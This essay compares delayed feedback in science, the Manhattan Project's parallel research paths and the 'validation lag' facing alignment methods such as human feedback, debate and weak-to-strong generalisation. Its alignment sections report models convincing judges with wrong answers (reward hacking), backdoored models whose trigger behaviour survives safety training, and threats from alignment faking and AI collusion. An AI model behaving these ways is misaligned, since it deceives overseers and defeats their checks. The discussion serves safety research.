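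Random exploration of this kind continues during a lag because it doesn't depend on results. In a group of ten who all favour the old method, exploring 5 percent of the time would give about 50 trials of the new method over ten rounds, with a 24 percent chance of misleading results. Exploring 35 percent of the time would give about 350 trials and reduce that chance to 3 percent.

### Sparse networks and slow switching with a lag

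A lag makes sparse networks even slower. In Zollman's model, scientists see their neighbours' results but do not pass them on. If both neighbours of a scientist in a cycle use the old method, the scientist learns nothing about the new one until a neighbour switches to it, runs some trials and gets the results. Each step around the cycle therefore takes at least one lag.

Suppose ten neighbouring scientists in a ring of 100 favour the new method, and results take ten rounds to arrive. The scientists on the far side of the ring are 45 steps away, so they could not see any results on the new method for 450 rounds, compared with ten in a complete network. This exaggerates the problem, because real scientists pass on what they have read, but a lag can still multiply the harm from limiting communication.

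The benefit of limiting communication probably shrinks as well. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's advantage fell as scientists ran more trials per round, since larger batches produce misleading results less often. A lag has a similar effect, because each scientist has many trials under way before anyone can react to the first.

A scientist with Frey and Šešelja's ten rounds of inertia keeps testing a method despite seeing bad results, while a scientist waiting for results keeps testing because there are none to see yet. The two delays add up, so a scientist with ten rounds of inertia and a ten-round lag in results would use an inferior method for about twenty rounds before leaving it, even if every result was bad. In a field that is already slow to switch, a long lag may therefore keep bad methods in use for longer without doing much more to protect good ones.

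### Sharing opinions while waiting for results

Zollman's scientists share only their results. They don't tell each other their opinions or infer anything from what their colleagues choose to work on. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) let scientists share opinions too. Their *pluralist agents* consider several rival theories, and for each one they have a belief about what it predicts and a separate weight for how strongly they support it. They can share their predictions, their support, or both. *Monist agents* have a single set of beliefs about what they will observe.

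The simulations use a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. According to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so a burnt solid should get lighter. According to the oxygen theory, burning takes in gas, so the solid should get heavier. In the first experiment, 16 agents see solids lose mass until round 80 and gain it from then on. They come to support phlogiston, and after the change they are uncertain for a while before moving to oxygen. The move takes time because the new observations have to outweigh all the accumulated support for phlogiston.

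In the second experiment, eight agents observe how much gas is absorbed during burning and eight observe the change in mass. All of them initially give the phlogiston and oxygen theories equal probability, and burnt solids gain mass throughout. When the agents share only their predictions, the first group comes to favour phlogiston and the second comes to favour oxygen. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups favour oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues conclude that sharing support spreads a change of theory, while sharing predictions mostly makes forecasts more accurate.

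These agents receive observations whichever theory they support, so they can't get stuck for lack of evidence as Zollman's scientists can. Sharing support would be riskier in a community that has to choose what to test and then wait for the results. In Hallgren and colleagues' rule, each agent moves its support part of the way towards the group average. This spreads what some agents have learned when evidence is coming in, but during a lag, when nobody has learned anything yet, it only averages the opinions they started with.

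Zollman's four researchers can illustrate this. They start with beliefs of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and the last two are testing the new treatment. Suppose all four share their opinions, and each moves halfway towards the group's average every round, measured in log-odds as in Hallgren and colleagues' rule. The average corresponds to a belief of 0.497, so the researcher who started at 0.51 gives up the new treatment after three rounds, and the one who started at 0.66 after six. If results take ten rounds to arrive, nobody is testing the treatment when the first one comes in. The results of nine experiments are still on their way and may revive it, but there would have been twenty if the researchers had not shared their opinions.

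A delay in results therefore preserves a field's first mix of methods only if the scientists rely on their own judgement while they wait. In practice, they review each other's grant applications and hear each other's predictions at conferences, so a field with slow experiments has plenty of time to reach agreement before the results arrive.

### Experiments with groups of people

Psychologists and anthropologists have tested whether less contact helps real groups. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes a 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which teams of six developed technologies by building on earlier discoveries. Teams that explored too little early on lost the chance to make some later discoveries. Teams in which all six members saw every innovation failed to discover the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams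 were much more likely to find them, because small subgroups followed different paths and then combined their discoveries.

Šešelja's review of the evidence includes a 2008 experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues in which less connected groups also did better. But in a 2012 experiment by Mason and Duncan Watts, more connected groups did better. Šešelja attributes the difference to the task. In the 2012 experiment, participants who copied a good solution could still search for a better one by themselves.

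This fits the simulations fairly well. Limited contact helps when early choices rule out later ones, and hurts when people can easily explore after copying. Research with slow experiments looks more like the first case, since a group that spends its first ten years on one method can't get those years back.

However, these experiments varied who could see whose solutions, not how long participants waited for the results of their own attempts, so they are evidence about delays in sharing. The subgroups in Derex and Boyd's task could pursue different paths because each had its own discoveries to build on, which nobody has yet while results are delayed.

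### What diversity costs, and who should pay for it

Wu and O'Connor list many things besides sparse networks and stubbornness that can keep a community diverse, including mild confirmation bias, distrust between groups, companies that keep their research secret, and a dominant group that ignores the findings of a marginalised one. Each of these makes the community, or some of its members, more likely to reach the truth in at least one model. Most are hardly policies anyone should adopt, and sometimes only one group benefits. For example, when companies read academic papers but publish nothing, the companies' scientists reach the truth more often, while the academics do the exploring.

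They also describe three ways diversity does harm. It hurts people who depend on the inferior method, such as patients whose doctors are still using a worse treatment. Disagreement can become permanent when groups stop listening to each other or learn too slowly ever to agree. Outsiders can also exploit diversity. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

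A lag probably makes each of these worse. The first problem grows with every round in which people use the inferior method while waiting for results. Disagreements have more time to harden into rival camps. With a twenty-year lag, an industry that wants to delay regulation can truthfully say for twenty years that the results are not in yet.

Wu and O'Connor say a community would ideally behave like a well-designed bandit algorithm, with most scientists working on the most promising method and a few always testing the others. But scientists choose their own topics, so nobody can assign them to methods. The nearest practical equivalent is for funders to give most of their money to the leading method and reserve a smaller amount for less promising ones. Unlike a lag, this works even when all the scientists favour the same method, because the funder pays for work on the alternatives directly.

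Wu and O'Connor mention several obstacles. Many fields have no single funder who could coordinate the work, and American businesses carry out about 75 percent of the country's research and development. Some laboratories can't change methods without new equipment or years of retraining, so scientists working on the less promising methods may need long-term grants that protect them while the rest of the field moves on. They also risk their careers on everyone's behalf because they are less likely to make a discovery, and Wu and O'Connor think funders should compensate them.

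If results are delayed, the grants would have to last longer than the experiments. Scientists with a five-year grant for a method whose results take ten years have to apply for renewal before they have any results. If the reviewers then go by the general opinion of the method, they will tend to stop funding the alternative before its results arrive. The single agency in the research race could hold money back and wait for results, but it had only one method to pay for and no laboratories to keep open in the meantime.

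## The bomb project and the plutonium that arrived late

Between 1942 and 1945 the American government pursued several rival methods of building the atomic bomb, at enormous cost, before anyone knew which would work. Its leaders thought they could not wait for results. Economists still use the project as their best-known example of parallel research.

### Four routes and no front runner

An atomic bomb needs material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction, and physicists knew of two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the rest, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, can make it from ordinary uranium.

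Engineers were considering three ways of separating uranium isotopes. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. In a centrifuge, spinning drives the heavier molecules outwards. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a beam of charged atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply.

According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a review in May 1942 found no front runner and recommended pushing all three methods and the pile towards full production as fast as possible. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, had asked the chemist James Conant for recommendations on every approach regardless of cost. The Nuclear Museum says Conant then refused to abandon any production method, although his committee pleaded with him and the army could hardly believe the resources required.

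Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, counts five approaches at this stage, each with an expected cost of about $100 million. He reports that their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. A funder who backed only those two would have lost one of them within a year and had no plutonium.

The centrifuge failed first. The engineering company Westinghouse had built a model, but vibration kept breaking its parts. In late October 1942 Conant called it the "weakest horse", and on 12 November the project's Military Policy Committee cancelled it. At the same meeting the committee kept gaseous diffusion, even though the Columbia University group working on it had not yet produced any uranium-235 and had no reliable barrier, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The committee dropped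 a method with bad early results and kept one with almost no results, as a learner who followed upper confidence bounds might well have done.

The committee also sent the three remaining methods straight to full scale, without pilot plants. President Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. Bush's report to him itemised costs of $0.5 billion, but the government eventually spent more than $2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945.

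| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant | $478 million |
| Hanford, the site of the plutonium-producing reactors | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs | $74 million |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million |
| Thermal diffusion plant, a separation method added later | $16 million |

The three main routes each cost four to five times the $100 million that planners had expected, and together they took about 73 percent of the budget. All three contributed to the bombs dropped on Japan. Hanford's plutonium went into the Nagasaki bomb, and Scherer notes that engineers combined gaseous diffusion with electromagnetic separation to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Planners had backed these two methods as alternatives, but engineers used both on the same uranium.

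In 1960 the economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean wrote that the method that produced the first bomb's material had once looked among the least promising. Scherer is sceptical, objecting that they name neither the method nor the date and that the methods' rankings kept changing.

### Thin Man

Los Alamos at first planned to use a gun in both the uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb. The gun would fire one piece of the material into another. Each piece would be too small to sustain a chain reaction, but the two together would be large enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, concentrated the early work on the plutonium version, called Thin Man, because plutonium was harder to handle.

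A gun-type bomb works only if few stray neutrons are present while the pieces come together. If a neutron starts the chain reaction too early, the pieces melt or fly apart and the bomb releases little energy. So whether the design would work with plutonium depended on how many neutrons plutonium emits by itself.

The first plutonium samples suggested that a gun would work. Scientists at the physicist Ernest Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory made them in tiny amounts in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and they were almost entirely plutonium-239. In a reactor, plutonium spends much longer among neutrons, and some of its atoms absorb another one and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239 and releases neutrons when it does. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this was likely.

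Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the arrival of the first sample of reactor-made plutonium to 5 April 1944. The sample came from X-10, a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Emilio Segrè found plutonium-240 in it, and on 17 July, 103 days after the sample arrived, the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Atomic Archive's *Fat Man* places the discovery at Hanford, but Hanford's first reactor did not start until September 1944.

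The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, much faster than a gun can join two pieces. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on it since 1943. After the July decision, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it, with one division for the explosives and another for the bomb itself. The first implosion device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the gun was cancelled.

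Without implosion, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless for the war. The site cost $390 million, while everything at Los Alamos, including the gun, the theoretical work and the implosion research, cost $74 million. Continuing work on a second bomb design therefore cost far less than the factory whose output depended on it.

The cyclotron samples were what bandit theorists call an early signal, but they did not predict the final result. Testing more cyclotron plutonium would have been as useless as repeating Palmer's biopsies with the same stain, because researchers could learn the properties of reactor plutonium only by testing it.

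The pilot reactor that supplied the first reactor-made plutonium was almost not built. According to the Department of Energy, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, drafted a report for Roosevelt in December 1942 that recommended skipping the pilot stage. The project built the pilot reactor anyway. Without it, the first such plutonium would have come from Hanford at least five months later. Implosion took a year to develop after the July 1944 decision, so that delay would probably have pushed the plutonium bomb past the end of the war.

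### Three prototypes at once

After the war, economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, asked when a government should pay for rival designs. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects make the most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

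Scherer retells the example from Nelson's better-known article of 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop one of the good ones.

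Nelson did not consider building prototypes one after another, so Scherer added that option. The Air Force builds a prototype, abandons it if the design is poor, and builds another, up to a total of three. It develops the third whatever the test shows. The last two columns below were calculated from the same assumptions with simple arithmetic, and the first of the two uses Nelson's figure of $1 million for each month the fighter takes.

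| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Cost including time | Chance of finishing in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | $148m | 40% |
| Two at once | $88m | 50.8 months | $138.8m | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m | 78% |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m | 40% |

Building two prototypes costs less than building one, even if time doesn't matter, because the second makes it less likely that the project ends up with an expensive, poor design. Building prototypes one after another costs the least money but takes the longest. If time matters as much as Nelson assumed, the best plan is to build three at once.

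The choice between the last two plans depends on how long a prototype takes. Each extra month at that stage adds one month to building three at once but nearly two months, on average, to building them in turn, because the Air Force often has to repeat the stage. If time is valued at $1 million a month, building in turn is cheaper when a prototype takes less than about 11 months; otherwise building three at once is cheaper. With a 40-month deadline, building in turn gives no better chance of success than building a single prototype, because a second one would finish too late.

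Another of Scherer's examples shows how many more projects a planner must start when results come too late to guide later decisions. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and the planner wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods. If every project produces a result within one period, the cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops at the first success. On average, the planner starts about 23 projects. If each project took all six periods to produce a result, the planner would have to start about 60 at once.

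When benefits are modest, most of this expense is not worth it, which may be why small-scale university research usually runs one trial at a time. In Scherer's simulations, spreading trials over two periods was substantially more profitable than running them all in the first, but using three or four periods added little further profit.

### Search with a deadline

The Pandora's box problem introduced earlier comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). In the original version, each box takes time to open. In the paper's example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At 10 percent interest per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing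 only omega is worth 19.7.

As with the two closed boxes, the best plan starts with the long shot, omega, and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. But this plan can take three periods, and Weitzman's model rules out both parallel search and a binding deadline.

If the firm in the example must have its process within two periods, it has no time to try one after the other. Its best plan is then to develop both at once, which is worth 55.9 by the same arithmetic. That is only 0.4 more than developing alpha alone, because alpha always saves something. The bomb's planners had no safe option in 1942, since all their routes could have failed completely.

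Lee and Li study search deadlines in *Sequential Search with Adaptive Intensity*. A searcher with no deadline should try the same number of options in each period until the search ends. When there is a deadline, trying options one at a time is generally not the best plan, and a searcher who has found nothing new should try more options per period as the deadline approaches.

That advice depends on results arriving within the period. When results lag, the heaviest spending has to come earlier. The bomb's planners committed to full-scale plants in December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first explosion.

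### Eliminating methods before the end

Parallel projects are much cheaper if the developer can drop the bad ones halfway. Burton Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, compares development to solving a crime by eliminating suspects quickly. Klein, also at RAND, drew on about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. In jet engines, a test of a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million could greatly improve predictions about a project whose serious problems might not appear until developers had spent $150 million. By the time they had spent a third to a half of the budget, developers usually knew which engines were good.

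If the developer learns nothing until the end, the early stages give no reason to drop either project, so the developer pays for both in full and the second is only insurance. Klein thought such cases were rare. A small analysis of cost estimates for 22 weapon systems supported his view, since the estimates improved fairly steadily during development. But engineers could test the hardware from his projects in parts, and a tree that has to survive for five years has fewer parts to test.

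The bomb project had both kinds of uncertainty. A model was enough to eliminate the centrifuge, and a small sample was enough to eliminate Thin Man. Nobody could compare the diffusion and electromagnetic plants as cheaply, and each cost about half a billion dollars.

### How far the example carries

The project's budget was exceptional because delay was so expensive. Brookings puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and the war's total cost to the United States at about $3.3 trillion. Spread evenly over the 45 months of American involvement, that is about $73 billion a month, more than three times the cost of the entire project. Paying for every plausible method was reasonable if it shortened the war even slightly. Most fields have no such reason to pay for every method, and few funders would tolerate spending four times the amount in the original report.

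The project's leaders also got decisive evidence before they had to rely on the riskier design. They tested the implosion bomb 24 days before using it over Nagasaki. They used the uranium gun bomb over Hiroshima without a full test, but they had good reasons to trust its simpler mechanism. In a field with long lags, people may have to use a method on a large scale before any comparable test.

Success and failure were also unusually easy to recognise. Segrè could count spontaneous fissions, and in about fifteen weeks his counts settled whether a plutonium gun would work, whereas the ulcer researchers needed decades.

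The project's fame is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from it. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how widely developers use parallel paths. His other examples, which include Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 lamp filament materials and the 81 compounds DuPont made in its search for nylon, all ended in a product. Economists seem to have left no comparable account of a programme whose parallel paths were plainly wasted, so nobody can say how often such waste happens.

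Waste is also hard to judge afterwards. In Nelson's example, the second and third prototypes make no difference about 62 percent of the time, because either the first was already good or all three were poor. An auditor would usually call them a waste, although buying them was the right decision. The heavy water plants, which cost the bomb project $27 million, look like similar insurance. Heavy water can replace graphite in a pile, and Hanford's reactors used graphite.

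*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models competing firms and finds that some duplication is useful because it raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but that too many firms may enter. The bomb project avoided this problem by having one funder, who could cancel the centrifuge over its supporters' objections. The centrifuge could not be ready during the war, but Scherer notes that it later became the preferred method of poorer countries, so the decision to cancel it looks different over a longer period.

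Parallel projects can also fail for the same reason, and then funding more of them helps little. Scherer makes this point about an organisation that launches many trials but favours one broad approach. If Los Alamos had asked several teams in 1943 to design competing plutonium guns, plutonium-240 would have ruled out all of them. Implosion was a useful alternative because it could tolerate the impurity, and the uranium gun was useful because it contained no plutonium.

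## Alignment methods waiting for the systems they are meant for

Segrè could find out whether a plutonium gun would work because, more than a year before the Nagasaki bomb, he had a sample from a pilot reactor of the kind of plutonium the bomb would use. Alignment researchers often have no such sample, because their methods are meant for AI systems more capable than the ones they can experiment on. In the meantime, they test the methods on weaker systems. The *validation lag* is the time between proposing an alignment method and testing it on the kind of system it was meant for.

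No published bandit or network model seems to include this lag, so applying those models to alignment means extrapolating from work on other problems.

### Three proposals and their tests

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The system produces short video clips of its behaviour, and a person picks the better clip of each pair. A second network learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices. If it gives two clips the scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

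e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. The system then trains to earn high scores.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method in the same paper on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The method was meant for systems like these, so the validation lag was zero. If the intended system is instead a general assistant, the lag was five years, because OpenAI used the method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions.

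The method assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks where they can't. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which one won, and both are trained to win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a dispute about prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a trillion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice gives a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. After about 40 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time can settle a very large class of problems this way if both sides argue perfectly. Whether debate works with people depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie in a debate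 than to refute a lie.

The first test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits, because language models in 2018 were too weak for it. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only six of them, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

Tests of debate in ordinary language came later. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, debate between AI models helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results in other settings were mixed.

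This history comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which went further and used debate to train a model. One Gemini model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, which does not change during training, judges eight times whether Alice's answer is right. If six of the eight judgements favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

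Without Bob, the model learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Debate needed careful adjustment, however. When Bob could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words.

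Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance.

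Both experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and neither paper's review of earlier work includes a test of debaters whose answers experts couldn't check.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the idea that a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak models as stand-ins for people and strong models as stand-ins for the superhuman systems people may have to supervise. They trained a strong model on answers from a weak one and measured the *performance gap recovered*:

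(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap, and it recovered nearly 80 percent with a training rule that rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. The student did much worse on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

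Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine AI agents that looked for better versions of the method. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small models in seven days. The agents recovered 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, neither of which they had worked on. Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement, but cautions that it tried only one idea and scored it simply.

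| Method | Proposed | First test on the intended kind of system | Years between | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2017 for simulated robots, 2022 for a general assistant | 0 or 5 | Standard for training assistants |
| Debate | 2018 | None yet | 8 so far | Helped in one training study on mathematics; mixed results when judges choose between answers |
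| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2023 | None yet | Almost 3 so far | Near-complete success between small models; no significant gain in one production trial |

Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation have not yet been tested on the systems they are meant for. Human feedback has been tested on tasks that people can judge, and its 2017 proposal did not go beyond such tasks. Burns and colleagues expect human feedback to scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

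A citrus trial takes five years no matter when the funder plants it, so results arrive one by one and the first can guide later choices. Alignment methods waiting for a particular kind of system would instead all get their results at about the same time, once researchers have such a system to test. A method proposed in 2018 would get results no earlier than one proposed in 2023.

Researchers may have to keep waiting for results even after the system exists. Burns and colleagues could calculate the performance gap recovered only because they had correct answers, and nobody will have those for tasks that people can't evaluate. Researchers also disagree about what would count as success.

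### A missing result and a payoff that changes

A validation lag means that nobody has observed a method's payoff yet. The adversarial bandit model covers a separate problem, in which the payoff changes. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and three months later users find a way around the training. The company observed the payoff on time, but the payoff later changed.

People often ask whether human feedback will "stop working" once models are superhuman, which makes a delayed result sound like a changing payoff. The method's payoff on requests that people can judge might stay exactly the same. Its payoff on tasks they can't judge is a separate quantity, which may already be fixed but which nobody has measured. The lag applies only to this second payoff.

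Results on present models are then early signals of results on future ones, and as with the citrus leaves, the theory guarantees that such signals help only if the link between signal and outcome stays the same. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why it might change. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a much smaller model. GPT-4 had also already trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak supervisor only had to bring out what GPT-4 had learned. No such text exists for abilities that no person has, so those may be harder to bring out. Both reasons suggest that the present results are too optimistic, though Burns and colleagues do not estimate by how much.

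### Research with and without feedback

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measure improved. In "normal science", they judge whether an experiment was interesting, a hypothesis fits the data, or the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can only think about the question, without experiments or proofs to rely on. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of agreeing on progress much weaker in conceptual research.

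He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. He is more worried about evaluating conceptual research, but expects empirical research to help. For example, researchers could study how AI systems behave on tasks that people can check well, and learn to predict their behavior on tasks that people check badly. He has considered the common arguments that empirical methods can't solve the alignment problem and doesn't find them decisive.

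A project can belong to more than one of these categories. Raising the share of the gap recovered between two small models is a number-go-up problem, which the nine agents nearly solved in five days. Whether a high share means anything for people supervising a superhuman system is currently mostly a conceptual question, and the agents did little to answer it in their 800 hours of work.

Other alignment researchers think every technical plan lacks the feedback that matters most, so its last step is untested. In their view, alignment is an ordinary science for present systems, because researchers can try something, see what happens and correct it. They can't do this for superintelligent systems, so their colleagues' opinions decide what counts as good work. Switching from theory to experiments doesn't solve the problem, and neither does switching back, because theorists who reason about superintelligence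 rely on ideas formed in a world without it.

Some people who hold this view still see value in the research. They want to make the step shorter by testing methods on systems that are only slightly superhuman in some respect, under conditions where a failure would be survivable. They add that AI companies would need to compete less fiercely to have time for this.

Both sides accept that experiments on present models leave some uncertainty, but they disagree about how much of it researchers can remove by studying how behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Carlsmith thinks such studies can be extremely powerful if the AI systems are not deliberately hiding something. The sceptics expect superhuman systems to differ in kind from present ones, so a pattern that held across ten generations of models could fail in the eleventh.

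A third group of researchers tries to get feedback early by deliberately making a model misbehave and then testing whether a method can detect or remove the misbehaviour. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave badly only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training together failed to remove this behaviour reliably. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to behave in a misaligned way before training it. Training overcame the instructions with or without debate, but accuracy was higher with debate.

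Such experiments give results within weeks. If a method can't remove a flaw that researchers planted and know how to trigger, it deserves less trust against flaws they don't know about. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted flaw may be easier to remove than one that develops by itself during training.

Companies already face the second kind of flaw. When Anthropic assessed the cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, it said that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviours. In bandit terms, the early signal was favourable but the final result, after release, was bad.

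### Should the work start early?

In a 2014 essay, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to do this kind of work. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like, so early work is more likely to go in the wrong direction. But some work is more valuable when done early. Setting a field's course is easier before many people have followed the wrong one, and researchers who train themselves or recruit others early have more time to benefit. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, so adding more people later doesn't make up for lost years. Ord concluded that the following decade should go mostly to setting the course and building up the field, with more research on specific risks in later decades.

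In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at the same Oxford institute, put more weight on early work. Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, each extra piece of work adds less than the one before, and more people will probably work on the problem later. So work done now is unusually valuable if dangerous AI comes soon, because little other work will exist by then.

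For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI comes early, when the field has done 100 researcher-years of work, and that it otherwise comes late, when the field has done 1,000. If the value of the work grows with its logarithm, one more researcher-year is worth about 1/100 in the early case and 1/1,000 in the late one. Work done now counts in both cases and is worth 0.0028 on average. Work done after the early date counts only in the late case and is worth 0.0008 on average. Working now is therefore better unless nearsightedness makes early work less than about 29 percent as useful as late work.

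The history of debate gives some support to Ord on both points. In 2018, Irving and colleagues could test their idea only on pictures of digits, and that test could not reveal the main practical problem of 2026, a critic that wins by writing more. Yet the 2026 experiments still use their basic design, in which two AI systems compete to persuade a weaker judge. The early work set a direction that others followed for eight years, and the missing test would show whether it was the right one.

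### Methods that could fail together

Alignment methods could all fail for the same reason, as competing plutonium guns would have. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate why this matters with ten safety methods that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together about once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures always coincide.

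The methods' failures may overlap only partly, but even partial overlap removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose half of each method's risk comes from a single condition that makes all ten fail. Then two methods together fail about 5.3 percent of the time and ten still fail about 5 percent of the time, so adding more methods of the same kind after the second achieves almost nothing.

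Dung and Mai considered seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or AI systems colluding with each other. They judged each combination by argument and by existing studies, without running experiments. For the three methods in the table above, they reached these judgements:

| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
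| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Not a problem | Unclear | Not a problem |
| Very high or suddenly rising capability | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
| Models pretend to be aligned early in training | Could fail | Not a problem | Could fail |
| AI systems collude | Not a problem | Could fail | Could fail |
| Narrow training on a bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
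| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |

Four of the seven conditions threaten all three methods. The methods that companies can most easily add to their present training have nearly all the same weaknesses. Two other proposals are more radical and have fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect them to cost much more. One, called Scientist AI, would build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. The other, iterated amplification, has people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

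They single out debate and *representation engineering*, which finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and changes them directly. By their analysis, representation engineering could fail if a model pretends to be aligned, and debate could fail through collusion, but only the last condition in the table threatens both.

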